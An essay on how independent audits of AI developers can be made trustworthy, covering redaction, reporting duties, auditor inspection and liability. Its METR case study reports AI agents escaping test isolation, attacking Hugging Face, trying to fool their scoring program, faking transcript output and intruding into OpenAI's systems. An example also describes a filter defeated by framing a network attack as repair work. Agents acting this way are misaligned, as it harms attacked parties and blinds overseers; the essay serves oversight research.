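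One sentence can contain both sensitive information and an embarrassing finding. An auditor might write, "The filter failed in 38 percent of attempts because it reads only the first 2,000 words of a prompt." The percentage is an adverse finding and should stay in the report, but the explanation should be withheld until the filter is fixed because attackers could use it. In harder cases, the auditor could ask whether the developer would have wanted the passage removed if the result had been good. For example, a developer can't plausibly call its filter's failure rate a trade secret if it advertises the success rate.

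These rules would put the principle into a contract:

1. The developer may request a redaction only to protect a trade secret, a security flaw, hazardous knowledge, personal data or something the law makes secret.
2. It gives a written reason for each passage, and the auditor decides. A dispute goes to an arbitrator with a deadline.
3. A redaction leaves a visible gap, labelled with its category.
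4. The auditor says whether the missing material would change a reader's view of the conclusions.
5. The regulator and the oversight body can read the unredacted text without giving a reason.

Developers will resist the second rule. They may fear that an auditor will underestimate how much a rival could infer from a harmless-looking number, and an auditor who has never built a frontier model will sometimes make that mistake. The arbitrator should therefore have technical advice, and the passage should stay hidden until the arbitrator rules.

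Readers also need the terms of the contract, because they can't otherwise tell what an auditor's silence means. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. In December 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, so developers can evidently publish such terms. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, an agreement that Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". It doesn't require the developer to reveal trade secrets, and an auditor who cannot get it should probably refuse the job.

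### When the auditor must tell a regulator

Since 1995, US law has required auditors of listed companies to report some illegal acts to people outside the company. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who comes across a possible illegal act must work out whether it probably happened. Unless the act is clearly trivial, the auditor must make sure management and the board's audit committee know about it.

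The auditor must also formally report the act to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard opinion as a result. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. The auditor must do this even if it resigns, and no private party can sue it over what that report says.

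Auditors rarely make such reports. The GAO counted about 30 to the SEC between 1996 and 2003, a period that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The threat of a report may have persuaded some boards to act earlier, and the count would not include those cases. But a report requires all the conditions to hold at once, and an auditor that wants to keep a client can usually persuade itself that one of them doesn't.

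European rules set fewer conditions on the duty to report. The auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must promptly tell the supervising authority about a material breach of the relevant laws, a serious threat to the company's survival or its own refusal to give an opinion. Disclosing these in good faith does not breach any contractual restriction, including a confidentiality clause.

Section 10A's deadlines are worth copying for AI audits, but its conditions are not, because much dangerous conduct by a developer is legal and its effect on the accounts is irrelevant. A contract could instead require the auditor to report a serious danger from a model to people outside the company, or a breach of the developer's published safety framework, if management has not fixed the problem within five business days. Voluntary audits have no designated regulator to receive these reports, so the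 contract has to name one and waive in advance any claim against the auditor for contacting it.

### Confidential peer review in nuclear power

Employees may be less candid with an auditor who has to report outside the company, for example to a regulator. The US nuclear industry took this worry seriously when its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO sends teams of its own staff and people from other plants to inspect each plant roughly every two years. It grades each plant from 1 to 5 and keeps the results confidential.

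The grades still have consequences. Chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the system and takes its title from the main incentive, which is that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them. The court reasoned that companies would be less willing to volunteer such information if the government released it.

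Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows that candid criticism given in confidence can have little force until a regulator with the power to close the plant steps in. INPO had criticised the plant's management privately for years without getting much change. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote bluntly to the owner's board, and senior executives left.

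AI developers have a similar reason to police one another, since a disaster caused by one model could bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete much harder than regional electric utilities did in the 1980s, so they have more to lose by letting a rival's engineers inspect their work. They also have no equivalent of the NRC, which has inspectors at every plant. Confidential peer review would be a good way to exchange accounts of near misses, but it shouldn't count as an audit. It fails the fifth question in the test of moderate independence, because there is no guarantee that anyone outside the industry will learn what the reviewers found.

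### Leaks through a shared auditor

Developers may worry more about their information reaching rivals than about it reaching the regulator. When Coca-Cola's auditor merged with PepsiCo's in 1989, the new firm, Ernst & Young, gave up PepsiCo as a client. *Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice* (Aobdia, 2015) found that companies with more to lose from leaks were less likely to share an auditor with their rivals. *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2010) found that companies were similarly reluctant to share investment banks.

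These studies measure fear of leaks, not actual leaks, but leaks do happen. A partner at PwC Australia who was advising the government on new tax rules passed its confidential plans to colleagues, and the firm used the plans to seek business from multinational companies. This became a national scandal in 2023. The partner was not auditing anyone, but an AI auditor who also sells consulting would face a similar temptation.

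The usual answer is to give each client its own team and forbid the teams to share files or discuss the work. An English case shows that this may not be enough. KPMG had helped Prince Jefri of Brunei with a lawsuit and learned a great deal about his finances. It then accepted a job from Brunei's investment agency that involved tracing assets he might hold. KPMG used different staff and restricted their access to the files, but in 1998 the House of Lords stopped it from continuing. The judges thought that an effective barrier would normally have to be part of the firm's permanent structure, and KPMG had set this one up just for this job, between people who were used to working together.

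Most AI evaluators are too small for permanent barriers between teams. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI already uses six of Apollo's roughly 15 to 20 staff. If Apollo ran separate teams of that size at two more developers, it would have almost nobody left to review their work. A small firm could instead limit who sees each developer's trade secrets. The secrets would stay on the developer's premises, and the two or three people who had read them would wait perhaps six months before working on a rival's audit. The reviewer at head office would see the findings and supporting evidence, but not the secrets.

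Separation can also keep safety findings from teams that need them. If the audit team at one developer finds that a common training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, the audit team at another should know. One senior person outside both teams could pass on warnings in general terms, as the first table allows, and record each one for the oversight body.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

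The most detailed public account of how secrecy terms work in practice comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specific weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how to fool the program that scored them.

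OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR sent two staff members, Wijk and Cotra, and contracted Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour and reasoning between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI chose the dates and added one question, on whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not cover similar behaviour in training since May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

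Under the secrecy terms, METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Taken literally, this let OpenAI redact every finding. As a safeguard, METR could use a statement at the top of the report to tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let METR describe the gap. The published statement says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes.

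The evidence arrived in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First visit. METR starts with about 80 agent transcripts, asks for more and gets about 200 |
| 1–2 August | METR submits a draft that warns of gaps in the data; OpenAI comments; METR revises it |
| 3 August | METR proposes a fuller set of data but offers to publish without it if the report describes the gaps. OpenAI chooses this |
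| 5–7 August | Second visit and second report, which warns that the transcripts cover only a minority of the attack |
| 12 August | OpenAI sends comments and redactions, confirms the warning with its own estimate of roughly 30 percent, and invites METR back |
| 15–16 August | Third visit, with a set of about 1,200 transcripts that partly overlaps the first |
| 19–24 August | METR submits a new version, and OpenAI sends two more rounds of redactions |
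| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |

On the third visit, METR learned that some agents had faked parts of their records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained output that the command shown had not produced. One of the seven questions was whether the agents had taken steps to conceal their actions, so a report published after the second visit would have missed a large part of the answer. METR had no contractual right to the extra transcripts, but OpenAI offered them to address the limitations METR had described in its draft. This suggests that the freedom to describe missing evidence can be very useful even when the developer controls access.

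OpenAI mostly redacted technical details. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details about the length of the transcripts and how it had trained and used the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents. Some of these details may be real trade secrets, but how OpenAI trained the model could help explain its behavior, and readers have to take METR's word that nothing hidden would change the conclusions.

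Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the pressure on that judgement. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and they write that this affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. A stricter contract would have confined those comments to a signed reply.

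METR's access also had limits unrelated to redaction. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data. METR could do neither with the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. About 5 percent of the attacking agents were instances of that model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but doubted they would have detected any.

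When METR's first visit ended, its unfinished draft was still on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI sent it to the investigators' own accounts the next morning. Nothing suggests that OpenAI altered it, but a developer that controls what auditors take off-site could delay or keep their notes. Contracts for on-site work should require the auditor to deposit an encrypted copy of its notes with a third party each evening.

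OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the assessment had informed its analysis. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so the inquiry is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

### The firing of three OpenAI researchers

About five weeks after the report came out, news broke that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

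OpenAI explained the firings in general terms. It wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three researchers. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

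Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

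Balesni's and Wang's cases are different. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, she had asked for it to be removed, and she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to The Information, which had published an article about OpenAI's new models.

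OpenAI and the researchers disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues describe policies that it was still writing. Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published the policies or said which ones each person broke. The public also doesn't know what Korbak told METR, whether METR received anything it should not have, or whether the three dismissals had a common cause. OpenAI may be unable to say more without revealing confidential matters about former employees, and the researchers have an obvious interest in a favourable account. The public evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI punished anyone for helping an auditor.

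The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the four organisations in its November pilots. Those pilots gave evaluators less access than Sam Altman had promised in September, but no public evidence links this to the dismissals.

### Protected channels between staff and auditors

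Whatever the reason for the firings, an employee at any developer could reasonably conclude from them that talking to an auditor is risky. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The protocols OpenAI announced in November include a part on discussions with employees, which is a start, but Apollo's terms still restrict what it can publish from those discussions.

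A developer can send all of the auditor's questions through a single liaison. This makes leaks easier to trace, but the liaison's managers can influence what the auditor hears, and one person carries all the risk of deciding what to disclose. Alternatively, the developer can let any employee tell the auditor anything within the audit's scope. Because the auditor is already bound to secrecy, this is much less risky for the developer than an employee speaking to a journalist or a rival. Some risk remains, since each additional person who knows a secret can leak it.

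The second option is better for an audit that has to find out what managers did. The contract could reduce the danger by listing in advance the few subjects, such as unreleased model designs, that employees may discuss only in a secure room. It should also contain these protections:

- Employees can reach the auditor through a phone number or account that the developer does not run.
- Telling the auditor something within the scope does not count as mishandling information, even if a later policy forbids it.
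- The developer gives written reasons before it dismisses anyone who dealt with the auditor during the past year, and a reviewer outside management checks them within ten business days.
- The auditor may report that a contact has left, and whether this affected its work.

In the OpenAI case, such terms would have covered Korbak's conversations with METR if those conversations stayed within the seven questions. The terms would not have excused a leak to the press. They also would not have covered what Wang did with an executive's email or Balesni's discussions with other companies, since neither involved an auditor. The reviewer would still have seen OpenAI's written reasons in Korbak's and Balesni's cases and could have said whether the audit was one of those reasons.

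An employee who expects to be fired could contact the auditor to gain protection, and a developer might object to this. But the developer would only have to write down its reasons for the firing and wait two weeks. In the meantime, it could suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems.

### One adverse finding, with deadlines

The developer discussed earlier ran its promised hacking test two weeks after releasing the model. Suppose the test showed that the model will attack a company's network if the user describes the attack as repair work. Months later, the auditor finds the records, tries the same trick and discovers that the safety filter still doesn't block it. The table counts calendar days from that discovery, which falls on a Monday.

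| Day | What the auditor or developer does |
|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor lodges its draft with a third party, then gives management the draft finding and gives the security staff the prompt that defeats the filter |
| 1 | The auditor tells the board about the late test and the flaw, without the attack code |
| 7 | If the filter still fails, the auditor sends the board a formal notice |
| 8 | The board notifies the regulator and sends the auditor a copy |
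| 9 | If no copy has arrived, the auditor notifies the regulator itself |
| 14 | The developer's time to correct facts ends |
| 21 | The auditor sends the final report to the board, the regulator and the oversight body |
| 28 | The developer submits its redaction requests, with reasons |
| 35 | The auditor rules on them, and any dispute goes to the arbitrator for a week |
| 45 | The auditor publishes the redacted report and a summary |
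| 90 | The auditor publishes a general description of the flaw, unless the regulator has asked for more time |

Publication on day 45 comes 24 days after the developer receives the final report, within the 30 days that Illinois allows. The last deadline follows a custom in computer security, where researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

The developer asks for three redactions. The first is the prompt, which the auditor agrees to remove because attackers could use it. The second is the date of the test, which the developer says would reveal its confidential release schedule. The auditor refuses, because the release date is already public and the developer probably would not have objected if the test had been on time. The third is the share of attacks that succeeded, which the developer argues would encourage criminals. The arbitrator allows this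 figure to stay hidden until day 90. Until then, the report shows a gap labelled "security flaw", with a note that the missing number makes the finding more serious.

If the repair is finished by day 30, the auditor has its senior contact warn the other developers it audits to check how their filters handle requests for repair work. Those developers do not learn whose model failed until they read the public report. Next year's auditor gets the full finding, the prompt and the developer's reply, and can test whether the repair still works.

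On day 47 an engineer at the developer reads the published report, in which the auditor called the late test an oversight. She rings the auditor on the number in the contract and says a manager decided before the release to postpone the test. The auditor asks for the minutes of the release meeting, confirms her account and publishes a correction that doesn't name her.

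## Checking the auditor's work and detecting capture

The auditor who called a deliberate postponement an oversight may have made an honest mistake, or may have chosen the milder word to please a client. The engineer's phone call got the report corrected, but in most audits nobody will call. Someone other than the developer and the auditor has to check the auditor's work and be able to punish bad work.

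### Accreditation

An accreditor can keep out incompetent firms by examining an audit organisation's staff qualifications, methods and conflict-of-interest rules before the organisation takes on clients. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says he would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, and the programme would train academics to increase the number of disinterested auditors.

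Applying takes time and paperwork, which is a greater burden for an evaluator with 20 employees than for a large accounting firm. Accreditation is also weak evidence of honesty, since Gujarat's unreliable auditors all held state certificates. And an accreditor needs standards to test against, but Brown calls the field "the Wild West". A practical exam might avoid this problem. The accreditor could give each applicant a model with ten planted faults and count how many they find. Models change quickly, so applicants would have to retake the exam every year or so.

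### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB is a private non-profit under the SEC's supervision. It inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes how an inspection works:

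1. The inspectors choose which audits to examine and which parts of them. The firm has no say in the choice.
2. They read the working papers, which are the auditor's own record of what it did and found, and interview the audit team.
3. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they send a written comment, and the firm may reply in writing.
4. The PCAOB publishes a report. Part I.A lists the audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, without naming the companies.
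5. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months to the PCAOB's satisfaction.

The inspectors have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they see only what the auditor kept and what the company made public. They can catch an auditor who signed off without evidence but are much less likely to catch a company that supplied false evidence. In the running example, an inspector might notice that the auditor's file contained no record of the promised hacking test. If the auditor had removed every mention of the test, the inspector would discover the omission only by comparing the file with the developer's published promises.

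Inspectors mostly choose the audits that look riskiest. In 2019 the PCAOB chose 71 percent of the audits it inspected by risk, 22 percent at random and 7 percent to study particular topics, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). Choosing by risk finds more bad audits per inspector, but only a random sample shows how common they are.

This kind of oversight is expensive. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the PCAOB's budget at $362.1 million. Listed companies pay most of it through a compulsory fee, so the accounting firms do not fund their own inspector.

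### Do inspections improve audits?

Some governments have forbidden the PCAOB to inspect auditors in their countries, even those with clients listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

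Shroff studied non-US auditors that the PCAOB began inspecting in 2005. Financial reporting improved at all of their clients, including companies with no US listing, which suggests that the auditors had changed their general practice and not only their work on files an inspector might open. An early version of the analysis found no change in the clients' borrowing or investment until the PCAOB published its inspection reports. Long-term debt then rose by 11.5 percent and investment by 10.9 percent, apparently because lenders could now read the results.

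*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* reports that when inspectors found more deficiencies in audits of companies' internal controls, auditors gave more adverse opinions on those controls, including to clients whose accounts really did contain errors. This is some evidence that the additional warnings were not merely defensive. Audit fees also rose, so clients paid for part of the improvement.

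All three studies infer audit quality from published accounts and opinions, and none had a second team redo the audits, as the Gujarat experiment did. Still, they use different comparisons and point in the same direction, so the case for inspecting AI auditors is stronger than the case for rotating them.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

Inspections work best if auditors don't know which audits will be inspected. In 2015 KPMG, which had been getting poor inspection results, hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB's inspections division. He brought confidential documents with him, including a list of KPMG audits due for inspection. KPMG then hired another inspector, Cynthia Holder. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked later lists to her. In 2016 KPMG partners had staff secretly review the chosen audits again before the inspectors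 arrived.

Someone inside KPMG reported the leak in February 2017. The firm told the regulators and dismissed five partners and one other employee. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leak and over staff cheating on training exams.

A cooling-off period for inspectors would have delayed the two hires but would not have restrained Wada, who had not left. An AI oversight body could protect itself better by choosing the items for inspection at random on the morning of the visit, so that no list exists to be stolen beforehand. It could also compare the working papers with a copy that the auditor lodged elsewhere on the day it signed the report, which would expose any later alterations. Because insiders are often the first to know of deception, Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for whistleblowers who reveal that a developer misled its auditors or left out something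 important.

### The PCAOB under pressure

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) have recently done much better in PCAOB inspections. The table shows the share of their inspected audits that had a Part I.A deficiency. The figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) and, for the last year, its *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

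| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient audits | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the last drop. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. Ernst & Young improved most, from 28 to 5 percent. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the PCAOB's board or the SEC to remove findings from the drafts. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for Ernst & Young, and neither regulator has announced whether they took part in decisions about the firm.

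Kramer admits that this is speculation about a secret process. He puts the odds that chance produced the overall drop at 1 in 14,000, but that calculation can't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose. The rate had also been low before, at 12 percent in 2020. In the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the accounting profession attributes the drop to firms fixing the problems that earlier inspections found. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34 and 33 percent, so the inspectors were evidently still finding problems. But these rates would also fit a regulator that was lenient only towards the most powerful firms.

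The PCAOB has lost resources and independence. According to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026), the SEC appoints all five board members and approves the budget and auditing standards. It appointed four new members in January 2026, and the 2026 budget is 9.4 percent smaller than the previous one. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 and financial penalties halved to about $17.6 million in 2025.

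*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the PCAOB planned to close the office that represented investors. The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. But it set up five new enforcement units in November, according to *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026). Supporters of the cuts see them as discipline for an overgrown regulator. Whether or not they are right, one agency changed the direction of the whole PCAOB within about a year.

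### What the PIP certifier missed

Even a careful review of working papers might not have exposed the fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants by the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system since 1997, and PIP paid for the certification. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP employees later testified that they had hidden the industrial silicone before the auditors came. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the products or examine business records, unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV's liability, and in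 2021 a Paris appeals court found the company negligent. TÜV maintains that PIP deceived it too.

A patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown what PIP was buying. An AI auditor could similarly compare a developer's bills for computing power with the training runs the developer had declared. The auditor could also check that customers get the approved model by sending test prompts through an ordinary customer account that the developer doesn't know is the auditor's. The EU now requires certifiers of medical devices to make a surprise visit at least once every five years, which would be far too infrequent for AI.

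### How much a back-check can catch

A back-check goes beyond the auditor's file to the model itself and the developer's own records. Imagine that an auditor has passed a long list of items, such as "the developer ran the hacking test before release", and that one pass in five is wrong. A random item then has an 80 percent chance of being sound. The chance that five random items are all sound is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so re-testing five items catches at least one wrong pass with 67 percent probability. Re-testing ten catches at least one with 89 percent probability. In general, if a share *w* of the passes is wrong and the second team re-tests *k* items, the probability is

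1 − (1 − *w*)^*k*

| Share wrongly passed | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 1 in 20 | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 1 in 50 | 10% | 18% | 33% |

The formula assumes that the second team chooses at random from a long list and that neither the auditor nor the developer can predict the choice. With a short list, the chance of catching an error is slightly higher. If 10 of 50 items are wrong, re-testing five has a 69 percent chance of catching at least one.

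It also assumes that nothing has changed since the audit and that the second team recognises every wrong pass it meets, which is optimistic. If the team recognises only 70 percent of them, the figures of 67 and 89 percent fall to 53 and 78 percent. A team that tends to miss the same problems as the first auditor would do even worse.

A different result on a repeat test doesn't prove that the first auditor cheated, because results vary by chance. If a safety filter fails in 38 percent of attacks and two honest teams make 100 attempts each, the failure rates they measure could easily differ by ten percentage points. The oversight body should decide before the repeat test how large a difference calls for an explanation.

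The auditor in the running example is hiding a single skipped test, so the 67 percent does not apply. If the audit covered 50 items, five random re-tests would have a 10 percent chance of including the skipped one. There was already a 5 percent chance that someone would discover the silence another way, which brings the total chance of discovery to 14.5 percent. The expected cost of silence rises from $0.5 million to $1.45 million, well above the $0.8 million cost of honesty.

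The oversight body would not have to check every audit. If it checked one in three at random, the total chance of discovery would be 8.2 percent, just above the 8 percent at which honesty and silence cost the auditor the same. If it checked one in four, the chance would be 7.4 percent, and silence would cost less than honesty. These results depend on the invented figure of $10 million for the auditor's loss on discovery. If a discovered auditor kept most of its clients, the oversight body would have to check more often.

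A $1 million audit of 50 items averages $20,000 per item, so re-testing five would cost about $100,000, plus the time the second team needs to learn the developer's systems. The team could find more by focusing on the items that mattered most to the model's release. If there were ten of these, including the skipped test, re-testing five of them would have a 50 percent chance of finding it. But auditors would soon learn to be careful only with those ten, so some re-tests should still be chosen at random from all 50.

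### A name on the report

Requiring a named person to sign the report takes almost no effort. It makes the signer more careful and lets an oversight body track a bad auditor from one firm to the next, though a signature alone isn't enough to detect problems.

Evidence from accounting on naming the lead auditor is mixed. Carcello and Li (2013) found that audit quality improved in the UK after lead partners had to sign in their own names, though fees also rose. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little change in the United States after firms had to name the lead partner in a public filing. Since disclosing the name to investors seems to have made little difference there, a personal signature may work mainly through its effect on the person who signs. Requiring signatures from AI auditors is cheap enough to try.

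### Liability from both sides

Auditors who must compensate the people they harm have a reason to be careful even if no oversight body exists. Courts can also force both sides to hand over emails and working papers that no inspector has seen. After Congress made it harder to sue auditors in 1995, US auditors became less likely to warn of financial trouble before a client went bankrupt, according to Geiger and Raghunandan (2001). Other things changed in those years too, but the result is consistent with fear of lawsuits having kept auditors strict.

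Heavy liability can also drive auditors away. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less capital than developers and may rationally refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most valuable. A developer might also sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt its share price. Practitioners Fathom interviewed have similar worries, and Brown wants insurance designed for AI auditors.

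Unlimited liability could leave the most dangerous models to the worst auditors. For example, an auditor might make a profit of $150,000 on a $1 million audit. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that the model causes a disaster and a court orders the auditor to pay $200 million, the expected loss is $200,000, so a careful auditor would decline the job. A careless one with few assets might accept, because it can't lose more than it owns.

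With a cap of $20 million, the expected loss falls to $20,000 and the careful auditor can accept. Germany caps what auditors owe for ordinary negligence. In 2021, after the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, it raised the cap for auditors of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. The same division would suit AI audits. An auditor who missed a well-hidden training run would owe a limited, insurable sum, while one who knowingly concealed a skipped test would face unlimited liability.

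Brundage and colleagues favour a narrow safe harbour from liability for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. They warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. The developer should therefore stay liable for any damages above the auditor's cap. Even then, a court may take ten years to decide who was at fault, and victims may never be able to prove which model harmed them.

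### Taking away the licence

An oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's licence can put the auditor out of business, which makes the threat powerful but hard to carry out. Arthur Andersen gave up auditing listed companies in 2002 after a criminal conviction connected with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed, and large companies had four big accounting firms to choose from instead of five.

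Frontier AI has so few auditors that withdrawing one firm's approval could leave a developer with nobody to hire. Auditors would know this and might not believe a threat of withdrawal, so smaller penalties would be more credible. The oversight body could suspend the person who signed a bad report, bar the firm from taking new clients for six months, or make it pay for a second firm to review each audit. It could keep full withdrawal for firms that knowingly conceal findings, because their audits are worse than no audit.

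### An oversight body for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would give final approval to the standards. As a private body, it could pay more than a government does, which would help it compete with developers for staff. Similar bodies already supervise US securities brokers (FINRA) and the reliability of the electric grid (NERC). Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the body could inspect an audit by having a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat it, which would avoid the PCAOB's dependence on working papers.

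To protect against capture, the proposed body would also have diverse sources of funding and public rules on conflicts of interest. People from outside both AI and auditing would hold a significant share of the seats on its board. Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove members, so that no single government could control the body.

The PCAOB's recent history supports the last proposal, because the SEC replaced almost the whole board on its own. An AI body might have nine members, two chosen by each of three governments and three from universities and consumer groups. If at least two governments had to agree to remove a member, one hostile administration could not remove the board on its own. The body's funding needs the same protection. If it got a third of its income from each of three sources and kept a year's spending in reserve, it would have time to replace a source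 that withdrew.

### Objections to the proposal

The oversight body would be expensive for such a small market. If six developers each bought a $1 million audit every year, a body with 20 employees costing $250,000 each would spend $5 million a year to supervise $6 million of work. It would also recruit from the few hundred people who can test frontier models, so each inspector it hired might leave one fewer auditor. At first, a body of four or five people that hired teams for back-checks would be more sensible.

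Outsiders on the board may protect it from industry influence but not understand what its staff tell them. They would then depend on technical advisers who had probably worked for a developer or an auditor and might want to do so again. Giving the outsiders their own budget to commission a second technical opinion would help somewhat.

Sharing control among governments could cause deadlock. Each government might protect its own developers, and few would let foreign board members read about a model's hacking abilities. Allies could probably agree on common standards while each handled its own secrets, but a body that included both the United States and China would be much harder to run.

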